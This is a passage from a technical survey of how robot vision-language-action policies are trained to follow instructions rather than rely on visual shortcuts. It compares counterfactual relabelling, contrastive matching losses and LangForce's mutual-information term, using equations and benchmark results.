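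CAST also has no images of the states that its synthetic actions lead to. If the recorded arm reached for a carrot, a branch can show how to start moving towards a pot from the same image, but no camera recorded the arm approaching the pot. The branch therefore ends after a short movement. It still provides an alternative action at a point where the instruction matters, and other recordings may show how to continue. But if the new movement takes the arm somewhere unlike any recording, the policy has no example of what to do next. This matters more for an arm that has to grasp something than for a vehicle that can keep driving.

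Chen and colleagues argue in *ReSteer* that counterfactual generation of this kind does not carry over directly to long manipulation tasks that involve a lot of physical contact. They changed the instruction partway through tasks in LIBERO's Goal suite and measured how often each policy completed the new task. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 25% of the time, another VLA called MolmoAct 30%, and π0.5 40%, although all three complete more than 90% of the ordinary tasks. The policies succeeded less often when the instruction changed later in the task.

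ReSteer synthesizes transitions between tasks. It divides pick-and-place recordings into three stages: before the grasp, carrying and placing. For a state in one task, it selects a nearby state at the same stage of another task, and a motion planner generates the path between them. The policy trains on these paths, attempts the switches itself, and then trains further on only its successful attempts. The attempts provide images of the states that the policy actually reaches, which CAST lacks. On LIBERO, the success rate after a change of instruction rose by about ten percentage points. On a real robot in a kitchen scene, it was 2.2 times that of a policy fine-tuned only on human demonstrations. However, ReSteer needs a robot or simulator to run the attempts, whereas CAST needs only the existing recordings.

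Glossop and colleagues' experiments come closest to the second of the three tests from the first section, a new instruction in the same scene. Their navigation instructions include pairs such as "move to the left of the chair" and "move to the right of the chair". CounterfactualVLA succeeded in three of five trials with the first instruction and two of five with the second, while the standard VLA succeeded in one and none. The three mushroom placements provide a similar comparison for the arm. Glossop and colleagues do not report what happens without an instruction, or when the named object moves but the instruction stays the same. The navigation environments were not in the training data, so the robot could not have relied on remembered locations there, but the arm could have relied on remembered motions.

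### New combinations of demonstrated skills

CAST needs a policy that can produce an action for every new instruction. *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) trains on changed instructions without producing actions for them. It studies pick-and-place tasks in which the robot has seen each part of the task demonstrated but not the requested combination. For example, the demonstrations may include putting a wine bottle on a rack and a bowl on a stove, but never the bottle on the stove.

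Yang and colleagues first tested the released versions of four policies, including NVIDIA's VLA GR00T N1.7, on LIBERO's Goal suite. They used the suite's six pick-and-place tasks and five new pairings of the same objects and targets. They also recorded whether a policy completed one of the suite's original tasks instead of the one it was instructed to do.

| Policy | Success on demonstrated pairings | Success on new pairings | Instead completed a task with the named object | Instead completed a task with the named target |
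|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.6% | 2.9% | 9.6% | 48.8% |
| π0.5 | 97.4% | 50.9% | 38.4% | 2.8% |
| π0-FAST | 88.8% | 19.5% | 41.9% | 4.1% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1% | 2.0% | 39.3% | 25.5% |

The last three columns are shares of the trials on new pairings. Yang and colleagues interpret the substitutions as signs of a vision shortcut. That fits π0.5, which in one trial picked up the wine bottle as instructed but put it on the rack instead of the stove. No demonstration showed the arm holding the bottle and then putting it on the stove. π0's errors look more like trajectory retrieval. It took a different object to the named target, and the image alone could not have prompted this because all the Goal tasks begin in the same scene. Part of the instruction probably triggered a familiar task.

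### Aligning skills instead of generating actions

In CRAFT (counterfactual skill-representation alignment for fine-tuning), Yang and colleagues define a skill as an operation together with its object or target, such as picking the red cube or placing something on the blue plate. Suppose an image shows the arm approaching the blue cube, and the instruction changes to "pick the red cube and place it on the yellow plate". The dataset has no action for this combination, but other recordings show the robot picking the red cube. The movements in those recordings would not work here because the arm and cube are in different positions.

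CRAFT therefore separates what the robot should do from what it currently sees. It adds two groups of learned inputs to the vision-language model. One group reads the image and the instruction to produce a skill representation, while the other reads only the image to produce a state representation. The part of the policy that generates actions receives only these two representations from the vision-language model.

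Before training, a separate vision-language model marks the frame in each recording where one operation ends and the next begins. This gives every frame a skill label. The first new loss then makes the skill representation interchangeable between recordings of the same skill. Take a training example i and replace its skill representation with the one from example j. The policy's error at predicting the recorded action of i is then

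e(i ← j) = ‖v(xᵢ; stateᵢ, skillⱼ) − uᵢ‖² / σᵢ,

where xᵢ is the action chunk with noise added, v is the policy's prediction, uᵢ is its flow-matching target and σᵢ adjusts for the size of the movement. The error should be small when j shows the same skill and larger when it shows a different one. With one matching example p and several others n, the loss is

L_skill = −E log[ exp(−e(i ← p)/τ) / ( exp(−e(i ← p)/τ) + Σₙ exp(−e(i ← n)/τ) ) ],

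where the constant τ sets how sharply the loss separates them.

The second loss uses the counterfactual instructions. In the example above, the image with the blue cube and the instruction for the red cube together produce a skill representation. CRAFT inserts it into an example r from a recording in which the robot really does pick the red cube, and trains the policy to reproduce the action recorded there:

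L_change = E ‖v(xᵣ; stateᵣ, skill(oᵢ, l̃)) − uᵣ‖²,

where l̃ is the changed instruction. This loss adjusts only how the model forms the skill representation from the image and the new instruction. The part that generates actions stays fixed.

Some changes do not affect the current operation. If the arm is approaching the blue cube and only the destination changes, the recorded action is still correct, so CRAFT uses the original example as r. A third loss, L_preserve, covers these cases. The method assumes that a later step never changes the current one, which holds for cubes but not for every object. For example, a robot might need to grasp a mug differently to hang it up than to put it on a table.

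CRAFT adds no actions to the dataset, so the dataset still limits what relabelling can achieve. CRAFT gets around this limit by rewarding the policy when a changed instruction produces the representation of the right skill, which the ordinary loss does not measure. Whether the policy then makes the right movement in the original image depends on how well it combines skill and state representations that it has never seen together.

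### Results on new combinations

The first of Yang and colleagues' two simulated benchmarks has four cubes and four plates in the same four colours. The demonstrations cover only the four same-colour pairs, with 50 for each, and the test covers the other 12 pairs. At the start of an episode, the instruction gives 2 bits of information about which cube to pick. Once the gripper holds the blue cube, however, the destination in the demonstrations is always the blue plate, so the instruction adds no information. The policy can therefore learn to use the instruction for picking and ignore it for placing.

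The second benchmark adds a button to press at the end. It uses two colours, so there are two demonstrated combinations and six new ones. The table shows success on the new combinations.

| Method | Pick and place: π0.5 | π0 | GR00T | With button: π0.5 | π0 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning, all weights | 8.4% | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Best of three standard fine-tuning methods | 46.3% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 15.4% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
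| Separate skills run in sequence | 25.7% | 12.7% | 13.1% | 5.8% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Counterfactual Action Guidance | 66.5% | 6.8% | 4.9% | 21.8% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| CRAFT | 84.2% | 64.3% | 72.1% | 62.6% | 40.7% | 31.9% |

Success on the demonstrated combinations stayed at 94% or higher with CRAFT. For π0.5, the size of CRAFT's advantage depends on the method it is compared with. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights in the vision-language model, instead of all its weights, raised success on new pairs from 8.4% to 46.3%, and the run-time guidance method by Fang and colleagues raised it further. For π0 and GR00T, all the alternatives performed much worse than CRAFT.

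CRAFT's gain depended on using both kinds of changed instruction. On the first benchmark, π0.5 reached 0.3% with the skill loss alone, 0.4% with L_preserve added, 14.7% with L_change added instead, and 84.2% with all three losses. A possible reason is that L_change pairs each mixed-colour instruction with an image in which the arm is doing the wrong thing, so the policy may learn to abandon its current target whenever the colours differ. L_preserve adds examples in which the colours differ but the arm should carry on.

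The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain. Yang and colleagues evaluated six versions of each policy, saved at different points in training, selected the one that succeeded most often on the new combinations, and reported the results of those same trials. This probably inflates the scores, but they did it for every method, so it is unlikely to explain differences of this size. They trained each policy only once and did not compare CRAFT with CAST or ReSteer.

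On a real robot, CRAFT and standard fine-tuning were each used to train π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each same-colour pair. Each of the 12 new pairs was then tested five times, and CRAFT succeeded in 43 of 60 trials and standard fine-tuning in 9. On the demonstrated pairs, each succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. In one trial, where the instruction was to put the blue cube on the green plate, both policies picked up the blue cube, but the standard policy put it on the blue plate.

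CRAFT provides better evidence than CAST about the effect of changing the instruction while the scene stays fixed. Yang and colleagues gave π0.5 a single image, varied the named cube and sampled 30 action chunks for each colour. They did the same for the named plate with a second image. The predicted paths separated by colour with CRAFT but largely overlapped with standard fine-tuning. The success rates suggest that this sensitivity extends to new combinations, which goal binding requires.

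Some of the new combinations are closer to the demonstrations than others, however. On the benchmark with a button, GR00T's successes came mostly from two of the six combinations, those with a red cube, blue plate and blue button or a blue cube, red plate and red button. In both, the plate and button have the same colour, as in every demonstration, so only the step from cube to plate is new.

The simulated plates also never move, and each cube starts in the same quarter of the table as the plate of its colour. A policy could therefore treat "green plate" as the name of a fixed place on the table. Ruling this out requires a test that moves the plate and keeps the instruction the same. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen and colleagues argue that training needs such cases too, because otherwise a policy can keep relying on one remembered action per instruction.

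## Training against mismatched instructions (language matching and HULC)

An instruction that does not describe a recording can be useful in training as a negative example. If the recording shows a robot putting a cup on a plate, an additional loss can train the model to recognise that "open the drawer" is the wrong instruction for it. Mismatched instructions are different from negated ones such as "do not pick up the cup", which are real requests to avoid something. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains policies to follow negated instructions.

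Learning to reject wrong instructions teaches a model something about how words relate to images, but its actions may still not depend on the instruction. Whether they do depends on which wrong instructions are used in training and which part of the model the loss updates.

### Language matching

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group used a loss called language matching in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020). The group recorded about 610,000 episodes in which one person typed an instruction and another carried it out in the Playroom, a simulated set of rooms with toys and furniture. It then trained an agent to imitate both people.

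Language matching adds a classifier D to the agent. The classifier receives the agent's combined features for an image v and an instruction l, and estimates the probability that the two came from the same episode. For a batch of B episodes, the loss is

L_match = −(1/B) Σₙ Σₜ [ log D(vₙₜ, lₙ) + log(1 − D(vₙₜ, lₙ₊₁)) ],

where t counts the frames. Each episode borrows the instruction of the next one in the batch, and the last borrows from the first. The first term is small when the classifier accepts the true pair, and the second when it rejects the shuffled one. A classifier that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, per frame.

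Human raters judged that an agent trained by imitation alone did what it was asked in 20.1% of episodes, and that an agent trained with two additional losses did so in 37.3%. One of these losses was language matching, and the other trained the agent's features to identify the coloured objects in view, so the 17-point gain cannot be attributed to language matching alone.

Agents in the Playroom also had little opportunity to infer the task from vision alone. The rooms varied at random, people wrote about 320,000 different instructions, and an agent without language input succeeded less than 5% of the time. In a simpler test, where the instruction named an object to put on the bed, the imitation-only agent seemed to fetch objects at random, and adding the two losses improved its choices. The losses probably helped the agent learn what the words referred to, which is different from stopping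 a policy from ignoring words it doesn't need.

### HULC's contrastive loss

In *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Mees, Hermann and Burgard (2022) tested several such losses in one system, HULC. They trained it on play data from CALVIN, a simulated tabletop benchmark in which a policy must complete chains of up to five instructions. Only 1% of the data had language labels.

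HULC turns a window of up to 32 video frames into a vector xᵢ and its instruction into a vector yᵢ. It scores every pairing of video and instruction in a batch of M by

sᵢⱼ = exp(τ) · cos(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where cos is the cosine similarity and training adjusts τ. The loss is

L_contrast = −Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ].

HULC's loss has the same form as the one DIAL used to fine-tune its labelling model, but HULC uses it to train features inside the policy. The loss compares each video with every instruction in a batch of M, which gives M² − M false pairs, while language matching gives only M.

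Mees and colleagues trained each version three times. The classifier in their comparison comes from a later DeepMind agent and is trained with mismatched instructions made by shuffling the batch once, as in the Playroom.

| Additional loss | First instruction completed | All five completed | Average number completed in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 21.8% | 2.29 |
| Matching classifier | 79.5% | 20.9% | 2.29 |
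| Predicting the instruction's vector from the video | 82.5% | 23.5% | 2.45 |
| HULC's contrastive loss | 82.7% | 28.3% | 2.64 |

The averages varied by only 0.03 to 0.07 between runs, so HULC's gain of 0.35 instructions is real, while the matching classifier contributed nothing. Mees and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss works better because it has more negatives. That can't be the whole explanation, because predicting the instruction's vector beat the classifier without using any negatives.

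HULC uses the contrastive loss partly because many CALVIN instructions differ only in the colour of a block. But the average chain length also depends on how well the arm moves. Removing small random shifts of the training images, which are unrelated to language, lowered HULC's average chain length by 0.65 instructions, nearly twice the drop from removing the contrastive loss. The scores therefore don't establish how much of the gain came from choosing the right block.

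### Easy and hard negatives

More negatives help little if all of them are easy to reject. Consider a batch of four recordings from different scenes.

| Objects in view | True instruction | Shuffled instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Cup, plate | Put the cup on the plate | Open the drawer |
| Drawer, lamp | Open the drawer | Move the pan off the stove |
| Pan, stove | Move the pan off the stove | Put the carrot on the towel |
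| Carrot, towel | Put the carrot on the towel | Put the cup on the plate |

A model that only checks whether the named objects are visible gets all eight pairs right and can bring the matching loss close to zero without using any information about what the robot did. HULC's loss would use 12 false pairs instead of four, but the same check rejects all of them.

Now suppose all four recordings start from one table with a cup, a carrot, a plate and a towel. The robot puts the cup on the plate in the first, the cup on the towel in the second, the carrot on the plate in the third and the carrot on the towel in the fourth. Every instruction names objects that are on the table, so checking which objects are present leaves the matching loss at 1.39. For the first recording, "put the cup on the towel" is a hard negative because the robot could have done it in that scene but didn't.

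The difference between the two batches follows from the chain rule for mutual information. Let a stand for the recorded behaviour as a whole. Then

I(v, a; l) = I(v; l) + I(a; l | v).

The left side is the total information about the instruction in the opening image and the behaviour together. The first term on the right is the information in the image alone, and the second is what the behaviour adds once the image is known. With four equally likely instructions, the total is 2 bits in both batches.

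| Batch | From the image alone, I(v; l) | Added by the behaviour, I(a; l \| v) |
|---|---|---|
| Four different scenes | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| One shared scene | 0 bits | 2 bits |

A policy needs its instruction only for what the scene doesn't reveal about the task. Shuffling instructions across a varied dataset mainly trains the model to match instructions to scenes. The mutual information between scene v and instruction l, I(v; l) = H(l) − H(l | v), is largest when the scene gives the task away. Language matching is therefore easiest to satisfy on the datasets that encourage a policy to infer the task from vision and ignore its instruction.

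Hard negatives help only if the matching model can observe the behaviour. All four instructions fit the opening image of the shared table equally well, so training on that image alone cannot bring the average loss below 1.39 (ln 4). The Playroom classifier had some evidence of behaviour because the camera turned with the player. The group notes that "Lift a red robot" predicts a red object in the centre of the image. HULC computes its loss on a whole window of video. Its CALVIN comparison also used a single tabletop environment, where a shuffled instruction usually names something in the scene.

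Hard negatives can come from other recordings only when several tasks share a scene, and then the imitation loss already rewards a policy for using the instruction. If every recording of a scene shows the cup going onto the plate, a person or model has to write the hard negative. CAST, for example, uses a vision-language model to write counterfactual instructions. Even then, the model being trained can ignore the behaviour and learn that "put the cup on the plate" is always correct in that scene. To prevent this, the training data must include a case where "put the cup on the towel" is correct, which requires another demonstration or a synthetic action. A mismatched instruction only marks the recorded behaviour as wrong for that request, without showing what the robot should do instead.

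### Start and end images in GRIF

GRIF, the method of Myers, He and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, lets the matching model see the effect of the behaviour. It aligns each instruction with a pair of images, one from the start of the recording and one from the end. An instruction such as "move the metal pan to the left" describes a change, which the final image alone does not show. The loss closely resembles HULC's, with the similarity

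cos( f(l), h(v_start, v_end) ),

where f and h are two networks adapted from CLIP. Myers and colleagues halved and duplicated the first layer of CLIP's image network so that it could take two images at once.

A policy then learns from 7,000 labelled and 47,000 unlabelled recordings. For an unlabelled recording, h computes the task description from the images, while at run time f computes it from the instruction.

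Myers and colleagues explain that most examples in an ordinary batch would come from different scenes, so the model would learn to tell tasks apart by the objects present. To reduce these easy negatives, they drew half of each 256-example batch from the recordings in storage order, which keeps recordings of the same scene together.

On a real arm, GRIF did significantly better than every alternative on eight of 15 instructions that were not in the training data. On five of the tasks, with ten trials each, GRIF succeeded in 39 of 50 trials. A policy trained jointly on images and language, with no alignment loss, succeeded in 10, and one that pulled matching pairs together without using negatives succeeded in 26. GRIF beat the policy without negatives on only two of the five tasks, and that policy did as well or slightly better on the other three. The weaker policies often reached for the wrong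 object or put it in the wrong place.

Neither alternative used CLIP, so those numbers combine the benefits of CLIP and alignment. In closer comparisons, Myers and colleagues found that success dropped sharply when they kept CLIP but removed the alignment loss, and that the robot failed almost completely when they aligned the instruction with the end image alone. Leaving out the unlabelled recordings also lowered success, but mainly because the arm handled objects less well. These comparisons are stronger evidence than HULC's that alignment can improve the choice of target, although the robot might still have relied on familiar locations in its toy kitchen.

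### Negatives within and across tasks in LACMA

In *LACMA*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a contrastive loss on ALFRED, a simulated benchmark in which an agent moves through a house and handles objects. Each ALFRED task comes with an overall goal and a list of step-by-step instructions. The researchers had found that an existing agent, E.T., succeeded in 34.7% of tasks in familiar houses when given both, and still succeeded in 22.0% when given only the goal.

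At each moment t, the loss compares the agent's internal state zₜ with the vector w of every instruction step:

L = −Σₜ log[ exp(zₜ · w_current / τ) / Σₙ exp(zₜ · wₙ / τ) ].

The correct answer is the step the agent is carrying out. The negatives are the other steps of the same task and steps from other tasks. Steps from other tasks are probably easy to reject, because the agent's state already contains information from its own list of instructions. Other steps of the same task are harder to reject, because they refer to the same house and often the same objects. But the agent can often tell from its progress which step comes next, and identifying the step this way does not teach it to choose between two tasks that are both possible at that moment.

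LACMA also groups low-level movements into ten "meta-actions", such as "step left", which the agent predicts before the movements themselves. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested the two parts separately.

| Version | Success in familiar houses | Success in new houses |
|---|---|---|
| E.T. | 34.7% | 3.5% |
| Contrastive loss only | 35.4% | 5.0% |
| Meta-actions only | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Both | 36.9% | 8.2% |

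In new houses, the contrastive loss alone added about 12 successes in 821 episodes, which could be due to chance. The combination did better but still failed more than nine in ten tasks.

LACMA's training increased the agent's sensitivity to its instructions much more than its success at completing them. On a test of whether an agent changes its output when the instruction changes, LACMA scored 79.1% in new houses and E.T. scored 47.7%. Without the step-by-step instructions, LACMA's success fell to zero in both kinds of house, though, as with π0's low scores, the unfamiliar input may be enough to explain this.

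### Why aligned features may not change the action

The matching losses in HULC, GRIF and LACMA act on features, the vectors that a network computes on the way to an action. The imitation loss acts on the action itself. A policy can do well on both losses without using the matched features to choose its actions. Suppose one part of the network matches images to instructions perfectly, while another part predicts the action from the image alone. If each scene has only one recorded behaviour, both losses can be as low as possible, yet changing the instruction would have no effect on the robot.

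E.T.'s features held almost as much information about the current instruction step as LACMA's, but E.T. made much less use of it. Yang, Chen and colleagues trained a small network to identify the current step from the agent's internal state. In new houses, it picked the right step out of 100 candidates 87.9% of the time for E.T. and 91.2% for LACMA. LACMA's advantage was clearer with 5,000 candidates, at 46.4% compared with 28.2%. Li and colleagues make a similar point about negated instructions, arguing that changing the language features alone doesn't reliably change the action, so their method also adjusts the image features that the action generator uses. A later section covers evidence from VLAs that encoded instructions may not control the action.

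A loss on the action closes this gap by comparing the policy's own predictions. For a mismatched instruction l⁻, a simple version would be

L_action = max( 0, m − log π(a | v, l) + log π(a | v, l⁻) ).

This loss reaches zero only when the recorded action is more probable under the true instruction than under the mismatched one by at least a margin m. If a policy ignores language, both probabilities are the same and the loss is always m. CRAFT's skill loss is also of this kind, since it compares errors in predicting a recorded action. LangForce, the subject of the next section, uses a related likelihood ratio.

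Such a loss needs more carefully chosen negatives than a loss on features. With "put the cup on the plate" and "put the cup on the towel", the robot should reach for the cup under both instructions, which call for different actions only once it holds the cup. Applying the loss before then would penalise a correct movement. The loss also only makes the recorded action less likely under the wrong instruction, so a policy could satisfy it by moving somewhere useless, which would show instruction sensitivity but not goal binding.

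### Contrasting image regions in A3-VLA

*A3-VLA* (2026) keeps the true instruction and uses the wrong parts of the image as the negative. It finds the target object in each recording from the robot's movements, so nobody has to mark objects by hand. Image patches that stay still until the gripper makes contact and then change probably belong to the object. SAM2, a model that segments images and video, tracks these patches through the rest of the recording.

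The contrastive loss averages the features of the target's patches into p⁺, those of all other patches into p⁻, and those of the instruction's words into q. It is

L_region = −log[ exp(cos(p⁺, q)) / ( exp(cos(p⁺, q)) + exp(cos(p⁻, q)) ) ],

and applies only before contact, while the object is in clear view. A second loss acts on attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws from each image patch when it processes a word. If the average share of attention from the instruction's words to the target is A, the loss is

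L_attention = [ max(0, 0.25 − A) ]²,

so the model pays a penalty only when less than a quarter of the attention goes to the target. A third loss similarly directs attention from the robot's state to the robot's position in the image.

Training with all three losses raised average success on five tasks from VLABench, a simulated benchmark, from 47% to 64% for π0, from 16% to 40% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 42% to 67% for π0.5. The gains on RoboTwin were 6.5 to 9.8 percentage points. In the VLABench tests with π0, the contrastive loss accounted for little of the improvement.

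| Version of π0 | Average success on VLABench |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 47% |
| All three losses | 64% |
| Without the contrastive loss | 61% |
| Without attention from state to robot | 60% |
| Without attention from words to target | 52% |

Each average is taken over 250 episodes and has a standard error of about three percentage points. The 3-point contribution of the contrastive loss could therefore be due to chance, but the 12-point contribution of attention from words to target is unlikely to be.

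The effect may be small partly because the region negatives are easy. The vector p⁻ averages everything outside the target, including the table, the background and the robot. In a card-selection task, the other cards would be the hard negatives, but they contribute only some of the patches in that average. The loss also permits a vision shortcut if a scene always has the same target.

The real-robot results give better evidence about the choice of target. In a task that required picking up a specified bottle, π0 succeeded in 5 of 20 trials with standard training and 15 of 20 with the three losses. Trials also received a progress score of 1 for success, 0.5 for failing halfway and 0 for acting inconsistently with the instruction. The reported averages imply that the number of trials in which the policy acted inconsistently with the instruction fell from 13 to 3. But the main experiments in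 *A3-VLA* do not change the instruction while keeping the scene fixed, or move the named object while keeping the instruction fixed, so they do not show whether the policy found the bottle or remembered where it usually stood.

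## Making the policy's features predict the instruction (LangForce)

When a robot carries out its instruction, a person watching should be able to guess what the instruction was. A policy with the vision shortcut fails this test wherever a scene allows several tasks. Some methods therefore train a model to predict the instruction from the behaviour. Bayes' rule connects this prediction with the policy:

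π(a | v, l) = p(l | v, a) · p(a | v) / p(l | v).

The likelihood p(l | v, a) measures how well an action explains the instruction, and p(a | v) is a vision-only policy. If the instruction can be predicted from the image alone, p(l | v, a) and p(l | v) are nearly equal, so they cancel and leave the vision-only policy.

LangForce (Lian et al.) tries to prevent this by rewarding actions that predict the instruction better than the image does. The idea began in navigation, where an agent follows directions through a building.

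### Speakers and followers in navigation

Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, trained two models on about 7,200 routes through scanned buildings, each with three human-written instructions. The follower predicts a route r from an instruction, and the speaker predicts an instruction from a route. Before the follower's training, the speaker wrote instructions for 178,000 new routes. At test time, the follower proposed up to 40 routes, and the agent took the one with the highest value of

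P_speaker(l | r)^0.95 · P_follower(r | l)^0.05.

The choice therefore depended almost entirely on which route best explained the instruction.

In unfamiliar buildings, the follower alone succeeded 19.9% of the time. Training it on the new routes raised this to 24.6%, and also using the speaker to choose routes raised it to 39.3%. Part of the second gain came from comparing several routes, because success was 30.5% when the follower ranked its own candidates. Using the speaker to rank them added the other nine points or so. However, this method needs a map on which the agent can look ahead. When Fried and colleagues changed the search so that the agent could physically carry it out, the average path grew from 12 metres to 1,257.

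Kurita and Cho (2020), in *Generative Language-Grounded Policy in Vision-and-Language Navigation with Bayes' Rule*, removed the need to look ahead by scoring only the next move:

π(a | v, l) = p(l | v, a) / Σ p(l | v, a′),

where the sum covers every move a′ open to the agent. This is Bayes' rule with all moves equally likely beforehand, so a move gets no credit merely for being the usual one in that place. In unfamiliar buildings, the policy succeeded 47.6% of the time, compared with 43.1% for one that predicted the move directly.

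Kurita and Cho warn that a network trained only to raise p(l | v, a) for the recorded move may learn to generate the instruction from the view alone. Their loss therefore also lowers the instruction's probability under the other moves. This is practical when an agent chooses among a handful of directions, but a robot arm has a continuous range of action chunks.

A simpler approach keeps an ordinary policy and adds instruction prediction as an extra loss. *Vision-Language Navigation with Self-Supervised Auxiliary Reasoning Tasks* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2019) trained an agent to regenerate the words of its instruction from its features along the route. Success in unfamiliar buildings rose from 46.4% to 49.3%, a gain of about twice the standard error of the difference. With a classifier trained on shuffled instructions, which is similar to language matching, success reached 48.0% in unfamiliar buildings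 but fell from 58.6% to 56.5% in familiar ones.

Predicting more words correctly did not improve navigation. Training with one variant of the loss let the network predict 38.5% of the words correctly, compared with 26.0% for the standard version, but the agent's success rate was 48.2% instead of 49.3%. The agent's features had already received information from the instruction at earlier steps, so the network could recover some of the words by carrying them through its features, without relating them to the route.

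### How LangForce works

Lian and colleagues built LangForce on QwenGR00T, a VLA that combines the four-billion-parameter vision-language model Qwen3-VL with an action head, a separate network that generates action chunks by flow matching. They added 64 latent action queries, learned tokens that the vision-language model processes along with the image and the instruction. The action head receives only the features computed for these 64 tokens, whereas in QwenGR00T it receives the features of every image and instruction token.

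Qwen3-VL uses causal masking, so each token can draw information only from the tokens before it. The position of the queries therefore determines what information they can contain. During training, LangForce processes each example twice, with the same network weights but a different token order.

| Branch | Order of tokens | Information available to the queries | What the branch predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
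| Image-only branch | Image, queries, instruction | Image | Action and instruction |
| Full branch | Image, instruction, queries | Image and instruction | Action |

Write h(v) for the query features in the image-only branch and h(v, l) for those in the full branch. The training loss is

L = 0.7 · L_action(h(v, l)) + 0.3 · L_action(h(v)) − 0.1 · R,

R = log p(l | v, h(v)) − sg[ log p(l | v) ].

Both action losses measure the error in predicting the recorded action. The term R compares how well the network predicts the instruction when the instruction comes after the queries with how well it does when the instruction comes directly after the image. The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats its contents as a constant during training. Without it, the network could increase R by getting worse at predicting the instruction directly after the image.

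A second stop-gradient lets the image-only action loss update the action head but not the vision-language model. Lian and colleagues want the head to learn which actions are usual in a scene without pushing the vision-language model towards the vision shortcut. The robot uses only the full branch at run time, so LangForce adds no second pass then.

### The stated objective

The paper derives R from pointwise mutual information, which compares how often an action and an instruction occur together with how often they would if they were independent, given the image:

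PMI(a, l | v) = log [ p(a, l | v) / ( p(a | v) · p(l | v) ) ].

Replacing p(a, l | v) with π(a | v, l) · p(l | v) gives

PMI(a, l | v) = log π(a | v, l) − log p(a | v).

Replacing it instead with p(l | v, a) · p(a | v) gives

PMI(a, l | v) = log p(l | v, a) − log p(l | v).

Averaged over the dataset, this quantity is the conditional mutual information I(a; l | v). In the earlier example with 95 stove demonstrations and five drawer demonstrations, it would be 4.3 bits for the initial movement towards the drawer and 0.07 bits for the one towards the stove, if the estimates were exact. So the objective gives a high value to actions that are predictable from the instruction but not from the scene alone.

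It has two weaknesses even in this form. First, in a scene with only one recorded task, both versions are zero when the estimates are exact, regardless of what the policy would do under another instruction. Second, if p(a | v) is a fixed estimate, changing the policy affects only log π(a | v, l), which ordinary imitation learning already maximises.

### What the implemented term teaches

The term that LangForce actually optimises differs from this objective, because the recorded action is not an input to it. The paper treats the image-only queries as a stand-in for the action. But the network computes h(v) from the image alone, so once the image is known, h(v) adds no information about the instruction:

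I(l; h(v) | v) = 0, and so p(l | v, h(v)) = p(l | v).

If the network made both predictions as well as possible, R would be zero in every scene.

| Equally likely tasks in the scene | Average of the stated objective | R with the best possible predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 0 bits |

The middle column assumes that the action reveals the task. When R is above zero in practice, the network predicts the instruction better after the queries than directly after the image, even though both arrangements contain the same information.

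Because the stop-gradient makes log p(l | v) a constant during training, the only part of R that changes the network is log p(l | v, h(v)). Maximising it trains the network to predict the instruction from the image through the queries. Kurita and Cho warned about this behaviour, and LangForce has no counterpart to the part of their loss that compares actions.

A published copy of the training code, by Yu and Ye, in *LangForce.py*, computes R in this way. It also contains two features that the paper does not describe, and it is unclear whether the reported results used them. One averages R over only the 16 instruction tokens that are hardest to predict without the queries. The other is a gate that multiplies R by

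1 / (1 + exp( (n − 0.7 · n̄) / 0.5 )),

where n is the error in predicting the instruction directly after the image, in nats per token, and n̄ is its running average. If the average is 2 nats, the gate is 0.69 for an instruction with an error of 1 nat, 0.23 at 2 nats and 0.04 at 3 nats. R therefore has the most influence where the image already predicts the instruction well, and little in scenes that leave the task open.

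A network trained to predict instructions from images probably learns to encode the objects and places that a task is likely to involve in its query features. Those features could help the arm find and grasp things, since the full branch uses the same queries and weights. But R does not reward a policy for acting differently when the instruction changes.

Giving the instruction predictor other inputs does not easily avoid this problem. If it read the queries from the full branch, those queries could already contain the instruction. If it read the recorded action, it would learn to describe demonstrations, as a speaker does, but that alone would not change how the policy acts. Fried and colleagues avoided this limitation by using their speaker to choose between routes.

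### SimplerEnv and the ablations

Lian and colleagues trained LangForce on BridgeData V2 and Fractal and tested it on four SimplerEnv tasks, with 480 trials of each. Its average success rate was 66.5%, compared with 55.2% for QwenGR00T. They also trained versions of the model with only some of the components, which help separate the effect of the architecture from that of the loss.

| Version | Spoon on towel | Carrot on plate | Green block on yellow | Eggplant in basket | Average |
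|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenGR00T | 87.5% | 50.0% | 29.2% | 54.2% | 55.2% |
| QwenGR00T, also predicting the instruction from the image | 79.6% | 61.6% | 16.6% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
| Queries only | 74.6% | 58.3% | 29.2% | 67.9% | 57.5% |
| Queries and image-only action loss, without R | 80.8% | 61.0% | 30.8% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| Queries and R, without image-only action loss | 86.4% | 64.6% | 26.0% | 76.0% | 63.3% |
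| Complete LangForce | 89.6% | 63.8% | 33.3% | 79.2% | 66.5% |

The paper's abstract gives the gain as 11.3 percentage points, which matches these averages, but its list of contributions gives 8.8. The ablation discussion also lists LangForce's score as 63.5% instead of 66.5%. The mismatched figures may be left over from an earlier draft.

The comparison with QwenGR00T is less certain than 480 trials per task would suggest. Lian and colleagues took their baseline scores from earlier publications, and all four QwenGR00T rates are whole multiples of 1/24, as they would be if each task had 24 trials. In that case, the baseline average has a standard error of about 4.6 points. *StarVLA* (2026), which describes the codebase behind both models, reports 65.3% for its own model with the same design and the same Qwen3-VL. LangForce's score is only 1.2 points higher than that, although the training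 set-ups may differ.

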